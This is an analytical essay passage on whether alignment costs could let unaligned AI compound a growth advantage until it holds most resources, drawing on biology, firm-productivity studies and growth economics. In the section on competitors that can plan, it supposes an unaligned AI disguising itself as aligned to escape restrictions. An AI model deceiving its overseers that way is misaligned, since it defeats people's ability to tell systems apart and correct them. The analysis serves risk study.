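A much larger search suggests such changes are common. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared DNA from 15,836 ancient people and found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median selection coefficient (s) was 0.86%. They use a convention suited to organisms with two copies of each gene, in which a variant's log-odds change by s/2 per generation. At the median, a variant that started at 1% would reach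 only about 4% after 10,000 years.

Some variants spread and then declined. A variant of the gene TYK2 that makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from about 0% to 9% between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the diseases people faced may have changed. They also compared the ages of mutations with the time each would need to spread at its measured rate. About a third of the favoured variants were mutations that arose far earlier than that time would require, and another third were ancestral versions of the gene. The strength of selection must have changed in both groups, because at a constant rate these variants would already have replaced the alternatives.

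These findings weaken any forecast that extends a small growth gap over centuries. They don't show that such gaps usually close, because selection on some variants grew stronger. Genes also respond to pressures with no obvious economic equivalent. The studies also show that a small advantage is hard to measure. In simulations, Colbran and colleagues' method detected a 2% advantage only about half the time, even in Europe, where they had the most data.

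Migration can also look like a selective advantage. In South Asia, *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* finds that ancestry from Eurasian steppe herders explains almost all the differences between groups in how common the lactase variant is. Transfers of assets between aligned and unaligned AI could similarly be mistaken for a growth gap.

### Competitors that can plan

Unlike genes and viruses, people can foresee their own displacement. The British government tightened restrictions in the worst-affected regions on 20 December 2020 and imposed a national lockdown on 5 January 2021. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* found that during the lockdown, each case caused only about 0.8 new cases in three regions where Alpha made up at least 80% of infections, so the epidemic there shrank even though Alpha spread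 faster than other variants.

The lockdown reduced the number of Alpha infections without restoring the older lineages' share. If a restriction cuts the spread of both variants by the same proportion, the ratio of Alpha to the older lineages still grows by the same factor each generation. An annual tax on everyone's capital at the same rate would likewise slow both aligned and unaligned AI and leave the percentage-point gap between their growth rates unchanged. To protect the aligned share, a measure has to slow unaligned AI more than aligned AI, or speed up aligned AI.

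Such a measure is possible only if people can tell the two sides apart. Laboratories could recognise Alpha because a routine test failed to detect one of its genes, and the virus could not disguise itself in response. An unaligned AI that expected people to restrict it might imitate an aligned one while its share was small. People would then count its resources as part of the aligned share until the difference became visible.

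## Do efficiency gaps decide market share among real firms?

Economists have long applied the same reasoning to companies. A firm that gets more out of its workers and machines can charge less or earn more, so it should grow at the expense of less efficient rivals. Companies are a closer comparison for AI than genes or viruses, because they plan, borrow money and imitate each other.

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition favours firms that make a profit, even if their managers hit on the right methods by luck. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built the idea into models of whole industries in 1982, and Stanley Metcalfe was among the economists who later wrote it as a replicator equation. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, state it as:

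change in a firm's share = f(its productivity − the industry average) × its previous share

Here f is a function that rises with the productivity gap. The equation resembles the one for competing types of AI, but with productivity in place of the growth rate, so it also assumes that being more efficient makes a firm grow faster. In some models, efficient firms grow faster because they cut their prices and win customers. In Nelson and Winter's model, they make larger profits and, since outside money is hard to raise, can afford to invest more.

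### How much of firms' growth productivity explains

Dosi and colleagues tested the assumption on 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in four countries between 2000 and 2007. They measured productivity as value added (revenue minus the cost of all inputs except labour) per employee. They regressed each firm's yearly sales growth on its productivity that year, its productivity the year before, and its average productivity, comparing firms only within the same industry and country.

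The table gives the median result across industries. The third column shows the share of the variance in firms' yearly growth that productivity explains. The fourth shows the same for growth averaged over 2004 to 2007. The last shows how much of each industry's productivity growth came from employment shifting between firms rather than from firms becoming more productive.

| Country | Firms | Yearly growth explained | Average growth explained | Productivity growth from shifting shares |
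|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 19% | about 10% | 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | 18% | about 15% | −1% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 14% | about 10% | 6% |
| United States | 3,049 | 15% | about 15% | 9% |

The link between efficiency and market share is weak, even though firms differ widely in productivity. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average is more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. Selection is not clearly stronger in the United States and Britain, though one might expect inefficient firms to lose more market share in their freer markets.

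In an earlier study, *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues followed firms over a longer period, from 1989 to 2004 in France and from 1991 to 2004 in Italy, again with at least 20 employees each. They conclude that productivity typically accounts for less than 5% of the variance in yearly growth. This figure seems too low, because they treat their index as a fraction of the variance that their whole model explains, while their formula defines it as a fraction of the total variance. By the formula's definition, productivity explains about 12% of the total variance on average in both countries, much closer to the later results. When they averaged growth and productivity over four or five years, the index fell to about 4%.

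These percentages measure how well productivity predicts one firm's growth next year, but they are a poor guide to which group of firms will own most of an industry in a century. Dosi and colleagues found that growth rates within an industry had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in France and 40 in Britain. Suppose that half the firms in an industry grow one point a year faster on average than the other half, and the overall standard deviation is 20 points. Knowing which half a firm belongs to would explain only 0.06% of the variance in growth. Yet a one-point gap that never closed would reduce the slower group's share from 99% to 50% in 460 years, because random differences between firms largely cancel out across a large group and a persistent gap does not.

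### A larger effect that fades

The size of the effect matters more for compounding, and Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found a large one in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*. They used about two million yearly observations of US manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010. Their main measure of productivity was total factor productivity, which compares a plant's output with all its inputs instead of with labour alone. They estimated how a plant's productivity affected its employment growth over the following year, counting closures as well as shrinkage.

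A plant one standard deviation above its industry's average was about 1.5 times as productive as the average plant. In high-tech industries, such plants at firms less than five years old grew faster than average by 13 percentage points a year in the 1980s, 16 in the 1990s and 9 in the 2000s. At older high-tech firms, the advantage fell from 6 points to 5 and then 3. Outside high-tech industries, it fell from about 10 points to 6 at young firms and stayed near 5 at older ones.

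Decker and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to rising adjustment costs, which include anything that makes it harder for a business to expand or contract. Productivity differences between plants did not shrink over the same period, so narrower differences cannot explain the decline. In the version published in 2020, they also find that businesses respond less to productivity than they used to. In the earlier draft, they estimate that this left private-sector productivity about 5% lower in 2013 than it would otherwise have been. Selection among businesses can therefore weaken considerably within two decades, even in the industries that make computers.

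A growth advantage of 5 points a year would double a productive plant's size relative to an average plant in 14 years if it lasted. But in this sample, only about 60 to 70% of a plant's productivity advantage remained after a year. At 65%, a plant that starts 50% more productive than average is only about 5% more productive five years later. If its extra growth fades at the same rate, from 5 points in the first year to 3.25 in the second and so on, the total levels off at about 14 points. That leaves the plant about 15% larger, relative to an average plant, than it was at the start.

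Dosi and colleagues' regressions suggest a similar pattern for a different reason. When a firm's productivity rises by 10%, its sales typically grow about 2 percentage points faster that year. The previous year's productivity has a roughly equal and opposite effect, so a firm that becomes 10% more productive and stays that way sells about 2% more, then grows no faster than its rivals. Once changes in productivity are accounted for, its level explains almost none of the variance in growth, which contradicts most models of selection, including Nelson and Winter's. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the \`fitter'?*, likewise found that changes in relative productivity drove selection among new American firms. More productive newcomers were also more likely to survive, but productivity explained only a modest part of the differences in exit rates.

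Part of that pattern may come from the way productivity is measured. If demand for a firm's products jumps, its sales and its value added per worker can both rise that year, even if the firm has not become more efficient. The true effect of efficiency would then be even smaller.

A lasting efficiency gap can nonetheless transform an industry. Decker and colleagues cite research on American shops, where firms with a single location held half of sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. National chains, which were about 35% more productive, took almost all of the difference. The ratio of single-location firms' share to that of all other firms halved in 30 years, equivalent to a growth gap of about 2.3 points a year. Globalisation and information technology probably helped the chains to expand, so productivity may not explain the whole shift. But the case shows that a large efficiency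 advantage can produce only a modest growth gap.

### Why the efficient do not always grow

Fading advantages cannot be the whole explanation. In the French and Italian data, a firm's value added per worker in one year almost perfectly predicted its value added per worker in the next. This may be partly because firms with more machinery per worker look persistently more productive on that measure. By contrast, only about a fifth of a firm's unusual growth in one year carried over to the next.

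Bottazzi and colleagues separately tested the two halves of Nelson and Winter's argument, that efficient firms earn more and that profitable firms expand, and found the second link much weaker. Productivity explained about 35% of the variance in profit margins in Italy and 42% in France, but profit margins explained only 10% of the variance in growth in Italy and 7% in France. Many profitable firms evidently used their profits for something other than expansion.

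A less efficient firm can gain market share if it reinvests more of its profits. A firm that earns 12% on its capital and reinvests half of its profits grows at 6%, while one that earns 10% and reinvests 80% grows at 8%. The second firm gains share for as long as these rates hold.

Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that managers have considerable freedom over how much to invest, which markets to enter and what to charge. Many settle for a satisfactory profit instead of maximizing it. They have that freedom only where competition is mild enough for less efficient firms to survive. Customers who don't know a better product exists, or who find switching troublesome, would help keep competition mild.

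Some of the apparent weakness may also come from comparing firms that don't compete directly. Ferrari and Fiat both make cars, but an improvement at Fiat's factories is unlikely to cost Ferrari many customers. Dosi and colleagues think the replicator equation may work better within smaller markets of direct rivals than across a whole industry. Prices can also distort measures of productivity based on value added. A firm that charges more can look more productive without making anything more efficiently, and its higher prices may drive customers away.

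### Changes of lead among AI developers

The best product in the AI market changes often. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines models' scores on many tests into one index of ability. On that index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. No developer turned an advantage in ability into a lasting lead in that period, perhaps partly because rivals copy each other's methods.

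The lead can change hands often even when one developer consistently improves slightly more slowly, because developers release models at different times. Suppose two developers start level and each releases a model every 14 weeks, seven weeks after the other's latest. Both improve steadily, but one improves 1% more slowly. Each new model from the slower developer will still take the lead until that developer has fallen seven weeks behind, which takes 700 weeks, or more than 13 years. If it improved 10% more slowly, it would lose the lead permanently after 70 weeks. On these invented assumptions, 28 months of alternating leads would rule out a gap larger than about 6%, but not a gap of 1%.

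A developer's ability also differs from its resources. The developer with the second-best model may have more customers, cheaper computing or richer investors than the leader. Revenue is a closer measure of resources, and revenue shares can move quickly when growth rates are far apart. Suppose two developers start with equal revenue, and over the next eight months one doubles it while the other quadruples it. The faster developer's share rises from 50% to 67%. The growth gap is about 104 percentage points a year, and a one-point gap would take 69 years to have the same effect.

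Reported revenues for OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious companies to compare, need careful interpretation. A revenue run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so it can overstate what a company will earn if a good month does not last. The figures are also unaudited, and the two companies may count sales through partners differently. Neither company represents unaligned AI, so a change in their shares would show how fast customers can switch suppliers, but not whether alignment had slowed either company down. Revenue is also a poor measure of how much a developer can reinvest, since a company may spend most of it on running its models while paying for new data centres with investors' money.

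### Systems that reinvest everything

Bottazzi and colleagues found a weak link between returns and growth, but the link would be stronger for an AI system that put all its earnings into further growth. Such a system would have no shareholders to pay and no manager content with a satisfactory profit, so any difference in returns would become a difference in growth. It might also face lower adjustment costs, because copying software is quicker than hiring and training people, though building power stations and data centres would still take time. The evidence from manufacturing therefore probably understates how strongly efficiency would affect growth among such systems.

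Other obstacles to the more efficient system gaining share would remain. A system that designs drugs and one that trades shares would both need computing hardware and electricity, but otherwise they might compete as little as Ferrari and Fiat do. If rivals could adopt the same methods, an efficiency advantage could fade as fast as it does among American plants. A disadvantage from alignment would last longer if it came from the restrictions themselves, such as a rule against deceiving customers, because the aligned system could not remove it by learning its rival's techniques.

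The firm studies are also too short to show a small gap compounding. The longest series covers 30 years, in which a one-point gap in annual growth would reduce a share from 50% to only 43%. A single firm's growth can differ from the average by far more than one point in a single year. The studies show that efficiency is an unreliable predictor of growth, but if two groups grow at different rates for long enough, the gap still compounds, whatever caused it.

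Resources could shift from aligned to unaligned AI without changing companies' market shares. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that much of the selection in an economy takes place inside firms, as managers replace old equipment and methods with better ones. An AI company might similarly replace a closely supervised model with one that earns more because it has fewer constraints. If its competitors did the same, every company could keep its market share while the aligned share of resources fell.

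## Does alignment slow growth every period or lower output once?

A constant productivity loss from alignment doesn't necessarily slow growth every year. Suppose one side's AI systems are permanently 1% less productive because they are aligned. In some economies, that side would become slightly poorer than it would otherwise have been, then grow as fast as its rival. In others, it would grow more slowly for as long as growth lasted. Economists call a one-time proportional loss a level effect and a lasting reduction in the growth rate a growth effect. A level effect lowers the ratio of the aligned side's resources to its rival's once, while a growth effect keeps lowering it.

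### Why a constant penalty can stop mattering

In 1956, the economist Robert Solow described an economy that makes its output from capital and labour and invests a fixed fraction of what it produces. In a common version of his model, output is proportional to:

capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

The exponent α is the capital share, which in a competitive market is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital. It is also roughly the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Because α is below one, output less than doubles when the number of machines doubles but the number of workers doesn't. Each new machine adds less output than the one before, so growth slows until investment is only enough to replace worn-out machines and keep up with population and technology. From then on, output per person grows only as fast as technology improves. That rate is an input to the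 model, so a permanent penalty on output cannot change it.

The penalty still eventually lowers output by more than 1%. If output falls by 1%, so does investment, and the capital stock eventually becomes 1% smaller. With a capital share of one third, the missing capital reduces output by another third of a percent, which reduces investment again. The losses add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …, or 1.5%.

The table gives the total loss for other capital shares. The last column shows how long it takes for half of the loss beyond the initial 1% to occur, if wear, population growth and new technology together require investment equal to 8% of the capital stock each year.

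| Capital share | Long-run loss of output | Years for half the further loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 13 |
| 1/2 | 2.0% | 17 |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 87 |
| 0.99 | 63% | 866 |
| 1 | no limit | never |

A large majority would keep its lead after any of the limited losses. An aligned side that starts with 99% of resources and loses 9.6% of them still has 98.9% of the remaining total. Even a 63% loss leaves it with 97.3%.

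With a high capital share, however, a level effect can look like a growth effect for generations. At a share of 0.9, the penalty initially slows growth by 0.072 percentage points a year, and this gap takes 87 years to halve. At a share of 1, the gap is 0.08 points and never narrows. With only a few decades of data, it would be hard to tell a slowly shrinking gap from a permanent one.

### When machines do the work

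If the capital share is 1, output is proportional to capital. Economists call this an AK model, where K is capital and A is the output from each unit of it. Accumulation doesn't slow down, because the thousandth machine is as useful as the first. The economist Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, gives the long-run growth rate as:

growth rate = A × investment rate − depreciation rate

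Depreciation is the fraction of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Anything that permanently lowers A also permanently lowers the growth rate.

Economists have often dismissed this model because labour and land seem to play no part in it. *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) showed that it can also describe more realistic economies, because steady growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that can be produced without using, even indirectly, anything in fixed supply, such as land. Consumer goods and other kinds of capital can still depend on land.

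AI that replaces workers would bring an economy closer to this model, because a company could manufacture everything it needed to expand. Much of the income that now goes to labour would go to the owners of capital. Land, energy and minerals might still limit growth. If they were essential and received a tenth of all income, the capital share would stop rising at 0.9, and a 1% penalty would eventually lower output by about 10%.

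Growth can stop if every capital good needs an input in fixed supply and technology doesn't improve. Human oversight could become such an input if no aligned system could work without it.

Rebelo's analysis of taxes helps show which alignment costs would slow growth. A tax on investment has the same effect as a lower A, so it permanently slows growth. An income tax does too, because it amounts to taxing investment and consumption at the same rate. A tax on consumption alone doesn't change the growth rate, and in general neither does a tax on capital goods outside the core.

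By the same reasoning, safeguards that made AI entertainment more expensive would leave people with less to enjoy but would not slow the construction of power stations. Safeguards that made AI worse at designing chips or running robot factories would slow growth every year. This comparison assumes that customers don't switch to unaligned products, which would deprive the aligned side of income it could have reinvested.

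A penalty on only part of the core slows growth less. In another of Rebelo's models, the economy accumulates both machines and human skills, and uses each to produce the other. Suppose machines have a 20% share in producing skills, and skills have a 60% share in producing machines. A 1% penalty on producing machines and consumer goods then lowers the return on investment, before depreciation, by only about 0.25%, because producers rely more on skills. If producing skills required no machines, the penalty would not affect long-run growth. An aligned side could similarly limit its losses by relying more on the inputs that alignment penalized least.

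### What the historical record supports

Rich countries have not behaved like AK economies. Jones fitted a trend to US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987, where its prediction was only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year in the first period and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987, despite large changes in policy, education and trade.

Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, spending on long-lived equipment such as machinery rose from just over 4% of GDP to more than 7% in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In Japan, it rose from about 3.5% to more than 9%. In an AK economy, these increases should have permanently raised growth, but growth in the five countries, if anything, slowed.

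Jones then used data from 15 countries to estimate the effect of a permanent rise in investment of one percentage point of GDP. Output per person eventually rose by about 1.06%, with almost all of the gain arriving within six years. The Solow model predicts a gain of 1.33% if the capital share is 0.25, 2% if it is 0.33, and 36% if it is 0.9, so the estimate fits an economy in which labour still limits growth.

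These tests could have missed very small growth effects. When Jones compared average US growth before 1930 with growth after 1950, the difference was about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.69 to 1.88. A change of one percentage point, as large as the growth gap in the earlier examples, falls within that range.

Jones also examined several models from the early 1990s in which research drives economic growth and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. If the aligned side moved a tenth of its researchers from improving AI to making it safe, and could not use its rival's discoveries, its knowledge would grow a tenth more slowly permanently. Jones rejected these models because the number of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially while economic growth had not accelerated. In his own revised model, ordinary government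 policies do not change long-run growth. Diverting researchers to safety might likewise lower output without slowing long-run growth.

A later model suggests that small and large costs might have very different effects. Jaimovich and Rebelo (2012), in *Non-linear Effects of Taxation on Growth*, built it to explain why tax rates are generally uncorrelated with countries' growth, even though countries that drastically reduced the incentive to invest grew much more slowly. In the model, low or moderate taxes barely affect long-run growth, but high ones can severely damage it. This is only partly reassuring about a small alignment cost, because a tax reduces the share of a machine's output that the investor keeps, whereas a performance loss reduces the output itself.

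The evidence from whole countries also does not settle what happens when two owners invest in the same economy. In Solow's model, each additional machine earns less because the economy has more machines per worker, whoever owns them. If aligned owners always earned 1% less than unaligned owners on the same investments, their capital would keep growing more slowly even with a capital share of one third. For now, wages help offset this because people can save from their wages as well as from what their capital earns. If AI replaced most human labour, the aligned side would lose much of this income at the same time as a constant penalty on output began to slow growth permanently.

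### How depreciation magnifies a penalty

Suppose that an AK economy adds new capital equal to 10% of its stock each year and loses 5% to depreciation, so it grows at 5%. A 1% loss of output reduces the additions to 9.9%. Depreciation remains at 5%, so growth falls to 4.9%. The penalty has reduced the growth rate by 2% of its previous value, which is a relative gap (τ) of 0.02. In general:

relative gap = output penalty × (gross additions / net growth)

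If depreciation took 9 points instead of 5, the economy would grow at 1%, and the same penalty would cut its growth rate by a tenth. The penalty is therefore more serious relative to growth when equipment quickly becomes obsolete. It matters less in a very fast-growing economy. If the economy added 105% to its capital each year and lost 5%, a 1% penalty would lower its growth rate only from 100% to 98.95%.

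Yet the aligned side would lose share sooner in the fast economy. In either of the slower economies, the penalty cuts annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, so a 99% share would take about 4,600 years to fall to 50%. In the fast economy, the penalty cuts growth by 1.05 points, and the same fall would take about 440 years.

### One-time, recurring and deferrable costs

A single delay has a level effect. Suppose both sides' resources double every year, and the aligned side stops growing for two weeks because developers pause training to improve safeguards. When growth resumes, the aligned side has 2.6% less than it would have had without the pause, and the gap stays at 2.6%. The ratio of its resources to the unaligned side's falls from 99 to about 96.4, so it still has almost 99% of all resources.

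A two-week pause causes a larger loss when the economy grows faster. The loss is about 0.3% if resources double every ten years and 27% if they double every month. These figures assume that all growth stops during the pause. A developer that pauses training can usually keep selling its existing models, so it should lose less, unless customers leave and don't return.

If resources doubled every year, the nine-month delay that Leike reported for aligning GPT-3 would reduce them by 41%, and the later three-month delay would reduce them by 16%. Either loss could ruin a single company but make little difference to a side that controls 99% of the world's resources.

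Repeated delays are more dangerous than a single delay. If the aligned side paused for two weeks every year while resources doubled yearly, it would lose 3.8% of its growing time. Its growth rate would be about 2.7 percentage points lower, and its share of resources would fall from 99% to 50% in 173 years. Jones describes a similar pattern for investment. Each increase in the investment rate raises growth only temporarily, but a rate that keeps rising can raise average growth for 25 years.

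Developers would probably need to align each new generation of AI, but this may not put them further behind each time. Suppose a new model takes a year to build and another three months to align. If the developer can build the next model while it aligns the current one, it stays three months behind a rival that skips alignment. If it needs the aligned model to help build the next, the delay grows by three months with every generation. Each generation takes 15 months instead of 12, so the developer advances at four-fifths of its rival's speed.

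Oversight and performance losses recur for as long as AI systems operate. In the AK economy that adds 10% to its capital each period and loses 5%, monitoring that reduced output by 5% would lower growth from 5% to 4.5%. If each task needed 10% more computing, and computing was the only input, output would fall by 9.1% and growth would fall to about 4.1%. In Solow's model with a capital share of one third, the same increase in computing per task would eventually reduce output by 13% but leave its long-run growth rate unchanged.

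An aligned side can put off some spending, such as building beautiful cities or funding art, and reinvest its income until growth has slowed or the contest for resources is over. If wanting to spend on such things eventually were its only disadvantage, it could accumulate resources just as fast as a rival with no such plans.

People cannot postpone eating, but a fixed living cost does not lower the long-run growth rate of a side's resources. Suppose a side spends the same amount every year, equal to 10% of its first-year income, and reinvests the rest. Because its income grows while its spending stays fixed, the long-run effect is the same as losing 10% of its resources at the start. If the spending equalled half of first-year income, an initial share of 99% would fall only to 98% in the long run. At 90% of first-year income, it would fall to 91%. But if the side spent all its income from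 the beginning, it could not grow at all.

If living standards rise with income, the aligned side spends a constant fraction of its growing earnings, which slows its growth every period. People could defer consumption to grow faster, but they may reasonably refuse to live modestly for decades so that someone else can enjoy the savings, and their wealth might be lost or stolen before anyone spends it.

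### The dispute over a perpetual tax

In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, two commenters disagreed about the cost of keeping people alive and in charge. One estimated that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of GDP, and expected this share to fall as AI made the economy larger. The other replied that living as comfortably as people do today would take closer to 100% of current GDP, though this share would also fall as GDP grew.

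The more worried commenter compared two companies with the same budget of $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for $1,000 each. The other employs ten AI workers. If each AI can do what the person does, the all-AI company has ten workers to its rival's six. It can then attract more investment, charge less and eventually drive the other company out of business.

Whether this disadvantage lasts depends on how many people the company needs as it grows. If it needed only one person, a budget of $100,000 would also cover 95 AI workers, giving it 96 workers to its rival's 100. Its disadvantage would fall from 40% to 4%. But if it needed one person for every five AI workers, its disadvantage would remain 40% at any size. The example shows why a small company might go bankrupt, but it doesn't show that human control would permanently put a large one at a disadvantage.

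The other commenter thought the crux was whether alignment imposes a perpetual tax or a one-time one. Their example also had two companies, one that only wants its AI's descendants to gain power and one that wants its human owners to control as many resources as possible. The companies start with similar resources, and luck gives one of them a lead of up to three months.

If the second company already knows how to align its AI, the AI can gather resources exactly as its rival does and leave people to decide how to use them, so the company has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is unsolved, the company spends a month on it, which the commenter guessed might give a 50% chance of success. To stay ahead despite the delay, the company needs a lead of more than one month, and the chance of having one is one third. If the winner takes everything, the company's chance of winning with aligned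 AI is 1/3 × 1/2, or one sixth.

That is a threefold loss from a one-time delay, without any compounding. Part of the loss comes from assuming that a one-month delay is decisive, and the rest from the 50% chance that alignment fails. If both companies survived and their resources doubled every year, a month's delay would leave the careful company with only 5.6% fewer resources. It could expect about 49% of the combined total if alignment succeeded. Counting failure as a complete loss, its expected share would be about 24% instead of 17%.

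The one-time view also depends on aligned systems keeping their successors aligned using few resources. The commenter hoped that sufficiently good AI systems would try to preserve human control and improve their own alignment, but acknowledged that values might drift unless people accepted a substantial, long-lasting tax. So the two commenters partly disagreed about how reliable alignment would be once it was first achieved. A tax that declined over time would fall between their positions.

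Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the size of the alignment tax. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* asked whether the argument would still hold if everyone had their own aligned AI at no extra cost. A reply on behalf of Kulveit and colleagues said that even fully aligned personal AIs might fail to solve important collective action problems in people's favour. People could therefore lose influence without any growth gap between aligned and unaligned AI.

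### When people care less about the long run

Christiano regarded people's weaker concern for the long run as a one-time disadvantage, which might reduce their influence from 99% to about 90%. But if people reinvested only a tenth of their income while unaligned AI reinvested everything, the disadvantage would recur every year. At a 5% annual return, people's resources would grow at 0.5% a year and the AI's at 5%, and people's share would fall from 99% to 50% in 102 years.

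Rebelo's model shows how impatience can create a lasting gap even if nobody spends carelessly. Owners choose how much to save, and their spending eventually grows at:

(return on investment − impatience) / σ

Impatience is the yearly rate at which owners discount future benefits, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly they prefer to keep their spending steady over time. With a 7% return and a σ of 2, owners with no impatience grow at 3.5% a year, while owners with an impatience of 1% grow at 3%. In Solow's model, by contrast, the saving rate affects the long-run level of output but not its growth rate. Christiano's claim is therefore most plausible in an economy that still depends on labour, or if people save as much as the AI after an initial loss. He also suggested that the majority could tax savers to recover some of what it lost.

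Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could be enormous if people would, after careful thought, want to give the distant future far more weight. He also doubted that the loss would happen only once. Christiano replied that he was concerned about people who didn't understand or care about the long run, especially if they gave their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Such a transfer would reduce the aligned share, and the lost resources would then keep growing under the unaligned AI's control.

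### Values that cost speed

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that aligned AI could have a lasting disadvantage even if giving AI the right goals took no extra resources. He separates the labour an AI performs from the values that direct it. A security guard can protect your children because you care about them, even if the guard doesn't. An AI could similarly do all the competitive work on behalf of human values. But those values might rule out some of the fastest ways to gain power, and better alignment techniques would not remove that restriction.

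His most extreme example is a "locust-like" system that values only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn everything there to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy, even just to make paperclips, would not do this. Two paperclip makers could agree to stop a wasteful race, because both would have more material left. Locust-like systems would have no reason to agree, since consuming the galaxy is what they want.

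A constant difference in speed can matter even when neither side grows exponentially. If the locusts started a year late but travelled 1% faster, they would catch up after 100 years and reach every later galaxy first. They would also have destroyed much of what they captured, so they might control more territory but have fewer resources than their rivals. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know whether burning a galaxy would help anyone travel faster.

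His less exotic examples would burden aligned AI in different ways. An AI that refused to lie could lose a little money in every negotiation. Preventing values from drifting might take extra resources each time an AI built its successor. Protecting fragile human bodies could require a fixed amount of shelter and equipment, which would be a shrinking share of a growing economy. Careful reflection might delay only one important decision, or it might slow every new expansion.

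A commenter on the talk thought space warfare was about 80% likely to favour defenders, and estimated that completely unrestrained locusts would therefore destroy only around 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such claims about war in space. If defenders do have the advantage, a slower side could keep the galaxies it reached first, but it would still lose the race for unclaimed ones.

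## How many economic doublings does a decisive loss take?

If the relative gap in growth rates is 10%, the aligned side doubles nine times while the unaligned side doubles ten times. Suppose the aligned side starts with 99 times as many resources. To draw level, the unaligned side has to double about 6.63 more times than the aligned side, because 2^6.63 is about 99. It gains one doubling in every ten, so it draws level after about 66 of its own doublings.

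The same reasoning turns the earlier formula for years into one for economic doublings, where n counts the doublings of the faster side:

odds after n doublings = starting odds × 2^(−τn)

The odds halve every 1/τ doublings, whatever the growth rate. The table shows how long an aligned share of 99% takes to fall to 50%, in doublings and in years at three growth rates.

| Relative gap (τ) | Doublings | Doubling every 23 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
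|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 663 | 15,200 years | 663 years | 55 years |
| 5% | 133 | 3,050 years | 133 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 66 | 1,520 years | 66 years | 5.5 years |
| 20% | 33 | 760 years | 33 years | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 13 | 305 years | 13 years | 1.1 years |

If the slower side hardly grew, the relative gap would be near 100% and its share would fall to half in about seven doublings. Forethought considers such a case, where one AI company acquires $1 trillion of machinery while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's machinery could reproduce itself every month, nine doublings would take it to $512 trillion. Forethought would bet against such speed immediately after AI reaches human level, and estimates a doubling time of about a year then. A later note calls the faster scenario more plausible.

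### Today's growth on this scale

The slowest growth in the table is roughly today's. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output doubles about every 23 years.

Some parts of the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production doubles about every three years on average. The AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which Epoch AI describes as doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total stock, which includes older chips, tripled in 2025, a doubling time of under eight months.

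With nine-month doublings and a relative gap of 10%, a 99% share would fall to half in about 50 years. That would require computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, multiplying it by almost 10^20, and growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. Hanson (1998) observes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as the economy's size begins to limit them. A small gap in computing therefore has time to become decisive only if the wider economy speeds up too.

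*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly the economy could double if AI and robots could do all human work. The US government's input-output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder took the 2017 tables, replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculated the fastest rate at which such an economy could reproduce itself. Physical output doubled roughly every year. With construction time included, the doubling time was well under two years, and replacing fossil fuels brought it closer to two years. The first doubling of the whole economy would take several years, because few of the necessary robots and factories exist yet.

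In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests half its output and leaves the rest for people to consume doubles every 20 months, while one that reinvests everything doubles every 12, so the first grows about 40% more slowly. If an aligned majority consumed half its output while an unaligned minority reinvested everything, the majority's share would fall from 99% to 50% in less than 17 years. By then, its people would be consuming nearly a thousand times as much as at the start. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive, which would narrow the growth gap but leave less for people to consume.

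The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) doubts that GDP could sustain even 30% annual growth, a doubling every 2.6 years. It argues that production needs consumers, so owners who spent all their income on more machines would soon have factories without customers. An unaligned AI might escape this problem if it wanted the machines' output for its own ends. The disagreement is also partly about measurement, because Binder counts physical goods, whose prices would collapse as machines made more of them.

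Hanson's history of growth suggests that output could double much faster. He fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In the version he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and industry is moving the economy toward a doubling time of 6.3 years. If the next shift sped up growth by as large a factor as one of the earlier shifts did, output would double every one to three weeks.

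The evidence for this is thin, because it rests on very few transitions and rough guesses about prehistoric populations. The same extrapolation implies that the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other version of the model gives possible doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

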